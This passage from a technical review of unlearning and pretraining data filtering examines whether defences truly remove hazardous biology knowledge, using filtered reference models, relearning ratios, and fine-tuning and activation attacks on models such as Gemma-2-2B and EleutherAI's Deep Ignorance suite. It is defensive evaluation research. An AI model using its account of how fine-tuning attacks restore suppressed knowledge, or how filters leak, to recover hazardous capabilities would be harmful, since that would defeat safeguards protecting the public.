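The finding that matching outputs is not enough should carry over to larger models better than the finding that distillation fixes the problem. The matched model shows that a model can copy the reference's outputs and still relearn quickly, and nothing about larger models makes this obviously less likely. Whether distillation removes the knowledge depends on how completely the teacher suppresses it. Korean is an unusually easy case because it made up half of the training text and is easy to tell apart from English. Weapons-related virology, by contrast, is a small part of a much larger body of biology that the developer wants to keep.

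Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on the WMDP questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity. They found it hard to unlearn these subjects, especially biology, with the standard forget and retain texts. They suspect that the methods could meet their training objectives by relying on superficial differences between the two sets of texts. They needed another model to write questions and answers from both sets, so that the main remaining difference was the subject.

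UNDO then made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning but reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the original model scored 55%. After distillation, the model scored 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25%, the level of random guessing, with α = 0.6. The experiment therefore used α = 0.25 and no noise (β = 0). Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic.

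They attribute this to a lack of training. They were able to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma. With α = 0.6, the small language model needed about 35% of its corpus to recover, which for Gemma would be some 700 billion tokens. They expect that companies with the compute and the original data would get much better results. They may well be right, but nobody has shown this at Gemma's scale.

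The Gemma experiment also lacked a reference model, since making one would have required pretraining a copy of Gemma without the hazardous material. Lee and colleagues could compare UNDO with other defences under the same attacks, but not with a model that had never learned the subject, so the slower relearning can't show whether the knowledge was gone.

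## Building a reference by filtering pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues built the kind of reference that the Gemma experiment lacked. For *Deep Ignorance*, they pretrained several models of 6.9 billion weights with the same recipe, but removed text related to bioweapons from the training data for some of them. They wanted to know whether filtering could protect open-weight models from misuse. The filtered models can also serve as references in a test of unlearning, and are the largest references discussed so far.

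### Two filters for 410 million documents

Most of the training data came from DCLM, a collection of English web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used about 410 million of these documents, or 500 billion tokens. Running a large language model over all of them would be expensive, so they began with a keyword search.

They drew the keywords from the WMDP forget set, which has 24,453 scientific papers on biosecurity topics. (The paper's appendix counts only 15,231 papers at this step, the share set aside for building the filters and not for checking them.) They built the list in three steps:

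1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text.
2. The same model judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. O'Brien and colleagues compared the forget set with a second WMDP collection of ordinary biology papers. They kept a term only if papers from the forget set accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences.

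This left 6,178 terms. Some are clearly relevant, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others are common in many kinds of biology, such as "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that laboratories use as a glowing marker.

A program then searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stayed in the training data with no further check, including 91.58% of the web pages. Documents with two or more went on to the second stage or, in the stricter version of the filter, were removed.

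The second stage is a classifier, a fine-tuned copy of the small language model ModernBERT-Large. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of which contained the target knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts could also appear online in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers used a Llama model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught and Llama 3.3 had labelled.

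The classifier scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues chose this very low threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through.

### What the filters removed

Training began with the 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with 50 billion tokens of annealing, a phase in which developers reset the learning rate and use better, more specialised data. Half of the annealing data was new web text. The rest was mostly scientific papers (23% of the total), examples of instructions and answers (17%) and Wikipedia (7%). O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio, since otherwise the filters would have had little to remove.

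They applied the two stages in different combinations. The table gives the share of documents that each combination removed.

| Filter | Pretraining | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 9.36% (blocklist only) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 4.96% (blocklist, then classifier) |
| Extra weak | 0.94% (both, threshold 0.5) | 2.02% (both, threshold 0.5) |

The strong and weak filters are identical in pretraining, where each removed about 34.5 million web pages. They differ only in annealing, where the classifier restored nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data filtered with both stages and the low threshold throughout, a setup called the two-stage filter here. The extra weak filter differs from it only in the classifier's threshold.

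Filtering out biosecurity papers also lowers the share of science in the training data, which could make a model worse at science in general. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that contained blocklist terms but had passed the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

They also kept the total amount of training the same. Each filtered model trained for slightly more than one pass through its smaller corpus, until it too had reached 550 billion tokens. It therefore trained on some documents twice, unlike the unfiltered model. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. All other settings were identical, so any large difference between the models should come from the missing text.

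### The released models

O'Brien led the project at EleutherAI, a research organisation that publishes open models, and the group released 18 models from it. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists them all. They include everything that a relearning comparison needs:

- an unfiltered model;
- models with each of the filters above, which can act as references;
- defended models, made by applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, in one case with extra training against disturbances to its activations.

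The release also includes filtered models with circuit breaking added. For most models, it includes copies saved during training (101 from pretraining and 11 from annealing), so researchers can compare an unfiltered model with a filtered one at the same point in training. EleutherAI describes comparing unlearning algorithms with data filtering as a promising use of the models.

The models have not been trained to follow instructions, they often repeat themselves, and they work only in English. They are best suited to structured tests such as multiple-choice exams, and would be a poor choice for studying how a chatbot answers a request for help with a weapon.

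Two of the released models were trained partly on false papers. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the WMDP forget papers in two ways. One version contained subtle errors that a layperson would miss, and the other replaced the content with garbled high-school cell biology. They mixed these texts into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model, expecting it to know even less, but its score rose on most tests. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the style of biology to guess better on the exams. Whatever the reason, such a model has seen a lot of text about the subject and shouldn't be used as a never-trained reference.

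### Scores before any attack

The next table gives each model's accuracy after training, before anyone tried to recover the missing knowledge. The first two columns use the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, on which random guessing gives 25%. MMLU tests broad knowledge, PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

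| Model | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Extra weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| Two-stage filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
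| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 50.5% |

The strongly filtered model scores no better than chance when the answer choices are hidden. When they are shown, the weak and strong filters remove only about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. The rest could come from hazardous text that the filters missed, from general biology knowledge, or from test-taking shortcuts that the correction didn't remove.

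A filtered model might also do worse because it has seen fewer exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so practice with the format doesn't explain the difference.

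General ability hardly changed. MMLU fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 with the strong one. LAMBADA rose by seven points with the weak filter, but scores on this test are erratic: the unfiltered model scored 63% before annealing and only 47% afterwards, a much bigger change than any filter caused. Filtering probably did no large damage, and a difference of a point or two in the other columns means little.

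Ordinary biology is harder to protect because it shares so much vocabulary with the target. O'Brien and colleagues tested it separately with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out the virology and medical genetics questions, which overlap with WMDP-Bio. They describe the overall loss of general knowledge as minor, but they claim no net loss only for abilities outside biology. Any loss of ordinary biology in the reference would distort the relearning ratio, as described earlier.

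With the choices shown, the model with circuit breaking scores lower than every filtered model, although it was trained on all of the biosecurity text and its score soon recovers under fine-tuning.

The suite's unfiltered model is also fairly weak at biology. It scores 43.0% on the questions with the choices shown, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scores 64.6%. This leaves a gap of only eight or nine points between the unfiltered model and its best references, so modest noise could hide a difference in relearning. A more capable pair of models would allow a clearer comparison.

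### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one hazardous paragraph wastes the rest of it, and a document that looks harmless may still contain a few hazardous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an early example of the second problem. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was trained on English pages that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and it still picked up some of the basics.

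Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens. Their models, which have 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, are too small to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers try to remove medical knowledge instead. The main neighbouring subject they want to keep is biology.

Labelling single tokens is difficult because an annotator would have to mark every word. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, and selected 600 features associated with medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the features was active at all. The extension matters for phrases like "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is a medical word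 but the whole instruction is medical knowledge.

Running this procedure on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

They tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text, which keeps it coherent, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the labelled tokens and they contribute nothing to its training.

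To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, they trained models of 521 million weights on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. When the two methods did equal damage to medical knowledge, as measured by loss, filtering tokens did less damage to biology knowledge than filtering documents did.

The advantage was greatest in the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that, at 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the training to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. These figures depend on loss, which favours a method that directly changes what the model learns to predict. But the filtered models also scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, and one answered a health question by saying that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".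 Scores on science and humanities subjects outside biomedicine did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology.

Token filtering should make a better reference than document filtering, because the model trains on more of the ordinary text that the unfiltered model saw. It also introduces new differences. A model trained with removal has seen text full of placeholders, which the unfiltered model did not see. A model trained with masking has processed every medical sentence as context, and Rathi and Radford point out that it may have formed useful internal representations of the medical tokens. Such a model is hard to describe as "never trained" on medicine, so removal is the safer choice for a reference.

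### Leaving out a topic or a language

A developer who controls what goes into the corpus can avoid building a classifier. Shilov and colleagues made their two biology references this way, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classification service. They gave each article the one topic, out of the service's 64, with the highest score.

The labels take no extra work to obtain, but they are coarse. An article about a disease counts as medicine even if half of it describes a bacterium, so the reference trained without biology articles still learned some biology from the rest. It also had a higher loss than the unfiltered model on medicine, chemistry and earth science, even though it was trained on all of those articles. The biology articles had evidently helped the unfiltered model with those subjects. A second reference, trained without those three subjects as well, learned less biology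 but had an even higher loss on them.

Languages are much easier to separate. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They made the Spanish stories by machine-translating the English ones, so they knew the language of every document. A reference trained without the Spanish stories therefore has no labelling errors, and they use it as the ideal for judging imperfect methods. The Korean reference of Lee and colleagues works in the same way.

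The translation also limits what the Spanish experiment can show. The English stories have the same plots and characters as the Spanish ones, so the reference lacks only the language. Relearning Spanish mostly takes vocabulary and grammar. Virology involves thousands of separate facts, and a method that erases a language cleanly may be less effective at erasing them.

### Information in the prompt

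A filtered model can still use the facts it lacks if someone gives them to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version, and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

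The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers combine the abstract with background knowledge from training. Circuit breaking, by contrast, kept the models from answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. But no model withstood fine-tuning and the open-book test together.

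For open-weight models this is a weakness, since an attacker could connect a filtered model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues think the danger is limited, because a person with that search engine could find the same documents without the model. For a model on a company's own servers, the same property could be useful, because the company could keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

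The result also implies that the relearning test should be closed-book. If the prompt supplies the facts, for instance through worked examples, a reference model can answer correctly without having those facts in its weights.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well when the target is a behaviour rather than knowledge. Maini et al. (2025) and Li et al. (2025) each trained models on data filtered to remove toxic or otherwise harmful text. O'Brien et al. report that both groups then fine-tuned their models for safety and found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

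That explanation doesn't fit biosecurity, where the filtered models did well. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it holds only for what they call propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request. These don't require precise information. A model can put together an insult, for example, from words that appear in all kinds of harmless text. But scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part removes the knowledge.

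O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two models from Maini's project, each with 1.7 billion weights and already trained to follow instructions. One had been pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They attacked both in several ways, including fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the models 250 new harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade whether the models complied and how useful their answers were.

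The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. This supports the hypothesis but isn't a controlled test, because the biosecurity models and Maini's models differ in size, training data, filter and instruction training, as well as in whether the target is knowledge or behaviour. A cleaner experiment would start with one corpus and one training recipe, filter out a body of facts for one model and a behavioural tendency for another, and attack both in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

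Rathi and Radford draw a similar distinction. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. They attribute this to the model only having to tell the kinds of text it was trained on from the kinds it wasn't. Recognising toxicity is harder, because a model filtered for toxicity has still seen the individual words in other contexts. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

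Skills fall somewhere between facts and tendencies. In the experiments above, models that had never seen multiplication and division, or plot twists, were slow to pick them up at first. Neither ability is a list of facts, but like virology, both may be hard for a model to assemble from the text that remains. Toxicity doesn't meet this condition, because a model pretrained without toxic text would probably pick up the habit from a handful of examples, about as fast as a defended model that had merely been suppressing it. The relearning ratio would then be close to 1 whether or not the defence had removed anything.

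## What slips through the filter, and what is cut by mistake

A filter mistakenly leaves some of the target text in the corpus and removes some harmless text. The reference model trained on that corpus isn't quite a never-trained model, and either mistake changes how fast it relearns.

### How target knowledge survives

The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues lets through any document with fewer than two of its terms, so a page that describes a virus in everyday words can go straight into the training data.

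Shorter passages survive inside documents on other topics, like the French quotations from which GPT-2 learned some French. Token filtering is meant to catch such passages, but even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier differed from the pair's own labels on 11% of tokens.

A model can also work out facts that no document states. If one page says that a virus belongs to a certain family, and another says that soap destroys the outer coat of viruses in that family, a model trained on both could conclude that soap inactivates this virus. Rathi and Radford make a related point about their classifier. It looks for text about medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text may not mention medicine.

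Documents and passages that the filter misses make the comparison unfair, because they give the reference model information it was supposed to lack. Facts that the reference model infers don't, because a defended model that had really lost the documents could infer them too.

Small amounts of missed text seem to matter a lot. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly flipping a share of their classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in the corpus and some ordinary ones dropped out. They then trained models of up to 521 million weights on the altered corpus. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further errors made little difference once the rate was high. This would make sense if a model learns the most about a new subject from the first few pages it is trained on.

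It is unclear whether the documents a filter misses matter more in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering with an imperfect classifier became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights. But they warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through. Shilov and colleagues share this worry, citing research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. A filter that misses a fixed share of the target text would let through more documents as the corpus grows. A reference model of commercial size could therefore learn more of the knowledge it is meant to lack than the small references in these experiments did.

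### Checking the 44% figure

Precision and recall measure a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of removed documents that contained the target knowledge, and recall is the share of documents with that knowledge that the filter removed. Shilov and colleagues write that the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues has a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%.

The numbers are right, but they belong to the keyword blocklist, not to the ModernBERT classifier that reviews the blocklist's catches. O'Brien and colleagues report two results for the blocklist:

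| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and similar labelled texts | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 | 44.02% | 98.21% |

Neither row shows how the blocklist performs on ordinary web text. The web pages in the second row were sampled from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so every harmless page counts as a false alarm and every hazardous one as a success. This sampling is enough to explain the whole change between the rows. The test also doesn't measure recall on web pages, because it contains no page that the blocklist missed.

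The sample allows a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on web pages. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged pages and judged about 8,500 of them, or 11%, to contain the target knowledge. The extra weak filter gives a similar figure. The blocklist caught 8.42% of web pages, and the filter's classifier confirmed about a ninth of those, or 0.94% of all web pages. The two figures are not independent, however, because Llama's labels helped train the classifier. If 11% is right, about 31 million of the 34.5 million pages that the strong filter removed in pretraining were harmless.

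The number of missed pages is more speculative. If recall on the web were also 98%, the blocklist would have missed roughly 80,000 pages. At the corpus's average page length, that is about 100 million tokens, a third of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. Pages that escape have at most one blocklist term, so most probably contain little information about the subject. But recall on the web could be well below 98%, because the blocklist's terms came from research papers.

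The second stage only checks documents that the blocklist flagged, so it can't catch any that the blocklist missed. It puts some flagged documents back into the training data, which reduces over-filtering but risks more leakage.

### How each mistake bends the ratio

Let T* be the number of fine-tuning tokens that a perfectly filtered reference would need to reach the unfiltered model's score. Missed text gives a real reference a head start worth L tokens. Missing groundwork, such as the general biology that a strict filter removed, costs it G extra tokens. Then

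T(reference) = T* − L + G,

and the measured relearning ratio is

T(defended model) / (T* − L + G).

This is a simplification, because the two effects may not add up exactly and nobody can observe L and G directly. But it shows the direction of each error. The numbers below are invented, with T* set at 100 million tokens.

| Situation (invented) | T(reference) | T(defended) | Ratio with a perfect reference | Measured ratio |
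|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky reference (L = 40 million), defended model hides knowledge | 60 million | 60 million | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Over-filtered reference (G = 50 million), knowledge really gone | 150 million | 100 million | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Both mistakes (L = G = 40 million), defended model hides knowledge | 100 million | 60 million | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the defended model still retains enough virology to relearn the subject in 60% of the time it should take if the knowledge were gone. Enough virology also leaked through the filter for the reference model to learn it equally fast, so the ratio of their times is 1 and the defence appears to have worked. This is the more dangerous error because it could lead a developer to release the weights.

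In the second row, the defence removed the virology but left ordinary biology intact. The filter removed both from the reference model's training data, so the reference has to learn what a protein is before it can learn what a particular viral protein does. The defended model already has the general biology, so it relearns virology faster and wrongly appears to have retained it.

The measured ratio in the third row is correct only because the two mistakes happen to be the same size. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues makes both mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

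### Using a weak and a strict reference together

A tester who can't build a perfect reference can build two imperfect ones. A weak filter leaves in some target text but keeps the groundwork, so its reference should relearn too fast. A strict filter removes nearly all of the target text and much of the groundwork, so its reference should relearn too slowly. If both assumptions hold, T* lies between the two, and

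T(defended) / T(strict) ≤ true ratio ≤ T(defended) / T(weak).

A defended model that relearns faster than even the weak reference very likely still contains the knowledge. One that relearns at least as slowly as the strict reference passes the test. If its speed falls between the two, the result is inconclusive.

The two Wikipedia references of Shilov and colleagues, one trained without biology and the other also without its neighbouring subjects, work this way. To show what each filter cost, they fitted the curve

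loss = α · C^(−β)

to unfiltered models of four sizes, where C is the computation used in training and α and β are constants. They could then convert any model's loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. The table gives the shortfall for each reference compared with the full unfiltered model. A negative number means that the reference did better than the unfiltered model.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter |
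|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one, but it left the reference model with the equivalent of a third of the normal training in neighbouring subjects. The weak filter's 7% loss in those subjects isn't necessarily a mistake, because any model that has never read about biology will do somewhat worse in them.

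Despite these differences, the strict reference needed only 8% more tokens than the weak one to relearn biology. RMU's ratio is 0.14 against the strict reference and 0.15 against the weak one, so its failure doesn't depend on which filter is used. The gap between the references may be small partly because half of the fine-tuning text was about other subjects, which could have restored some of the background knowledge that the strict reference lacked. The gap might be much larger in a narrower attack.

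The strict end of the range is also less certain than the formula suggests. Because the labels cover whole articles, some biology could remain in articles such as a biography of a biologist. If enough did, even the strict reference would relearn faster than a never-trained model. Rathi and Radford found that stricter token filters brought models closer to the ideal of performing poorly on medicine and well on everything else, provided the models were large enough to learn the retained subjects from the remaining data. But stricter filters also lowered performance on all subjects.

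O'Brien and colleagues released models that would allow the same comparison at 6.9 billion weights, with filters ranging from extra weak to strong. The extra weak model isn't on their list of attacked models, so attack results for the weak end of that range are still missing.

### Leaving Spanish unlabelled on purpose

These experiments can't separate leakage from over-filtering, because the true labels are unknown. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem in their earlier experiment on English and Spanish children's stories, where they knew the language of every story. They moved a chosen share of the 718 million Spanish tokens into the unlabelled part of the data, as if a classifier had missed them. With filtering, the model trains on the missed stories but not on the rest of the Spanish.

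The filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories stayed in the training data, which means the models were learning the language. Rathi and Radford's random labelling errors had a similar effect on medicine, so in two quite different experiments the first mistakes weakened the filtering most.

Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with their own method, selective gradient masking. The model trains on all the data, but the label on each text determines which weights that text can affect. This is meant to confine the target knowledge to a small part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards. For the stories, they reserved part of every layer for that knowledge: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units (the working parts of a layer).

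| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as Spanish | learn | stay fixed |
| Labelled as English | switched off | learn |
| Unlabelled | learn | learn |

Switching off the reserved weights on English text teaches the rest of the network to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The unlabelled Spanish stories are the difficult part because they can change any weight in the network. But Shilov and colleagues found that these stories mostly changed the reserved weights anyway. Once labelled stories have taught those weights some Spanish, the weights also process new Spanish text, and so receive most of the adjustment. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how large an adjustment each kind of text produced in each group of weights. The evidence was weaker for the other weights, where English text produced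 only slightly larger adjustments than Spanish.

Gradient masking kept more Spanish out of the model than filtering did at every non-zero rate of missed stories tested. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through its training. The experiments also varied how often the labels wrongly marked English as Spanish. Filtering could match masking on Spanish only when the labels caught every Spanish story.

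A model trained this way is a defended model, not a reference, because its training data included the target text. But the experiment shows how leakage into a reference could distort the comparison. If the filter misses 1% of the Spanish, the filtered reference may be better at Spanish than the masked model. A relearning ratio above 1 could then reflect a leaky reference rather than a damaged defended model.

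### Measuring how much gets through

Shilov and colleagues also put a number on the knowledge that reaches the rest of the network. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss each time. For any masked model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to do equally well. The leakage rate is

leakage rate = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

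In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, went unlabelled. The masked model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage rate was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage rate of 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on every token the filter misses.

They repeated this with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million weights, and the leakage rate fell consistently as the models grew. In the largest model it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging, but all four models are tiny by commercial standards, and Spanish is easy for a network to separate from English. Virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, so it may not collect in the reserved weights as readily.

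The Wikipedia experiment was a harder test, because the target was biology and the labels contained natural errors. The masked model relearned biology as slowly as the strict reference, for a ratio of 1.0. Its ratio against the weak reference was 1.08, so it passed the criterion at both ends of the range. It also kept more medicine, chemistry and earth science than the strict reference, with a shortfall of 38% on the measure above. The same pattern of better forgetting for the same retained knowledge appeared when the target was military history and warfare.

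The masked model was somewhat worse at general knowledge than either reference, and that alone could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with copies of the two references from earlier in their training, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weak reference, and it stayed ahead of the strict one only for the first 100 steps or so. Its biology loss also fell faster than the weak reference's at first, before the two met. They took this as a sign that the method had erased some biology only superficially, so a small part of the knowledge may be hidden, though most of it seems to be gone.

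### When an above-chance score is not leakage

The 6.9-billion-weight models trained with the strong filter still scored 39.9% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, where guessing gives 25%. This difference does not show that knowledge leaked through the filter, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same questions. A model could therefore do better than the filtered ones without knowing any biology.

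To measure the effect of such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the four answer choices without the question. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored between 50% and 55%. Llama 3.3 has a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas random guessing would produce only about 20 such questions. The remaining 868 form the stricter "robust" set.

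| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 shortcut questions | The 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The robust set still contains shortcuts. After subtracting the 405 questions that all three models got right from each model's total, the models still got between 27% and 34% of the robust questions right without seeing the questions. Their extensive knowledge of biology may help them spot a false statement among the choices. But their scores are close to the filtered models' 34% to 35%, so most of the filtered models' remaining margin above chance could come from the answer choices alone.

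The robust set probably also misses some real differences. The gap between the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one is 24 points on the shortcut questions but under 9 points on the robust ones. If the shortcut questions tested only shortcuts, filtering shouldn't have made such a large difference, so some of them must also test knowledge of biology. Removing them discards that evidence.

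The second corrected test, known as a cloze test, avoids the problem by never showing the model the choices together. It computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, adjusts for length, and takes the most likely. The model therefore can't compare the choices or pick the longest one. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that only make sense with the choices visible, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

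A cloze test is also much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full multiple-choice set but only 46% on the cloze questions, where the suite's unfiltered model scores 36%. Because the unfiltered model scores so close to chance, the test might not detect a weak remnant of knowledge.

Comparing the two tests helps distinguish leakage from shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues tested every combination of the blocklist alone and the two-stage filter in pretraining and annealing. The four resulting models scored 34% to 37% on the robust set but 24.4% to 26.8% on the cloze questions. Guessing on the 1,076 cloze questions would typically give a score within about 1.3 points of 25%. The cloze scores show no clear sign of leakage, so shortcuts may account for much of the margin above chance on the robust set.

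Attacks on the models' activations support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to the activations that would make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format, but not in the cloze format. They suspect that the attack found a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions rather than uncovering hidden biology knowledge.

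### Filtering viral proteins

Biological models are another way to test filtering, because they are trained on sequences from known organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins as the target of filtering. It measures recovery in a similar way to tokens to baseline, by comparing the filtered models, after further training, with an unfiltered model of the same size.

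One of its checks repeats the measurement without retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses copy their genes into their hosts' DNA, so animal genomes contain sequences that resemble viral ones, and a filter that relies on the organism's name could miss them. Retroviruses also make up 926 of the 1,461 test sequences from viruses that infect humans, so a single recovery score for the whole set would mostly reflect them and could hide a different result for other viruses.

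## Comparing relearning speed with the reference

A tester can still run the relearning test with an imperfect reference, or with a weak and a strict one. The test requires three models (the unfiltered model, the defended model and the reference), texts about the target knowledge for fine-tuning, and a separate evaluation of that knowledge.

1. Test the unfiltered model. Its result is the finish line.
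2. Fine-tune the defended model and the reference on the same texts in the same mixture, and test both at regular intervals.
3. Repeat this at several learning rates. For each model, keep the run that reaches the finish line in the fewest tokens.
4. Repeat the chosen runs with different random seeds, average the token counts, and divide the defended model's count by the reference's.

Rathi and Radford choose a learning rate for each model in this way. *DETER* also searches over schedules for changing the learning rate during the run and averages results over three seeds. The invented numbers below show why the search matters.

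| Learning rate (invented) | Defended model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 40 million tokens | 200 million |
| 0.0001 | 15 million | 90 million |
| 0.001 | never reaches the finish line | 60 million |

The correct ratio is 15/60, or 0.25. A tester who tried only the highest learning rate would see the defended model fail to relearn and might conclude that the defence had worked, when the large adjustments had wrecked the model. With noisy runs, a model given more tries is also more likely to get a fast one by luck, so both models should get the same number of tries.

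It helps to fine-tune the unfiltered model too, because more training on the subject also raises its score. A defended model that regains the unfiltered model's original score may therefore still do worse than the unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger use the unfiltered model's score after fine-tuning as their standard for recovery.

### Thirteen million tokens against ninety-two

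Shilov and colleagues made this comparison on their 254-million-weight Wikipedia models. They updated all the weights and measured how much training each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology articles.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Ratio to weak filter | Ratio to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.15 | 0.14 |
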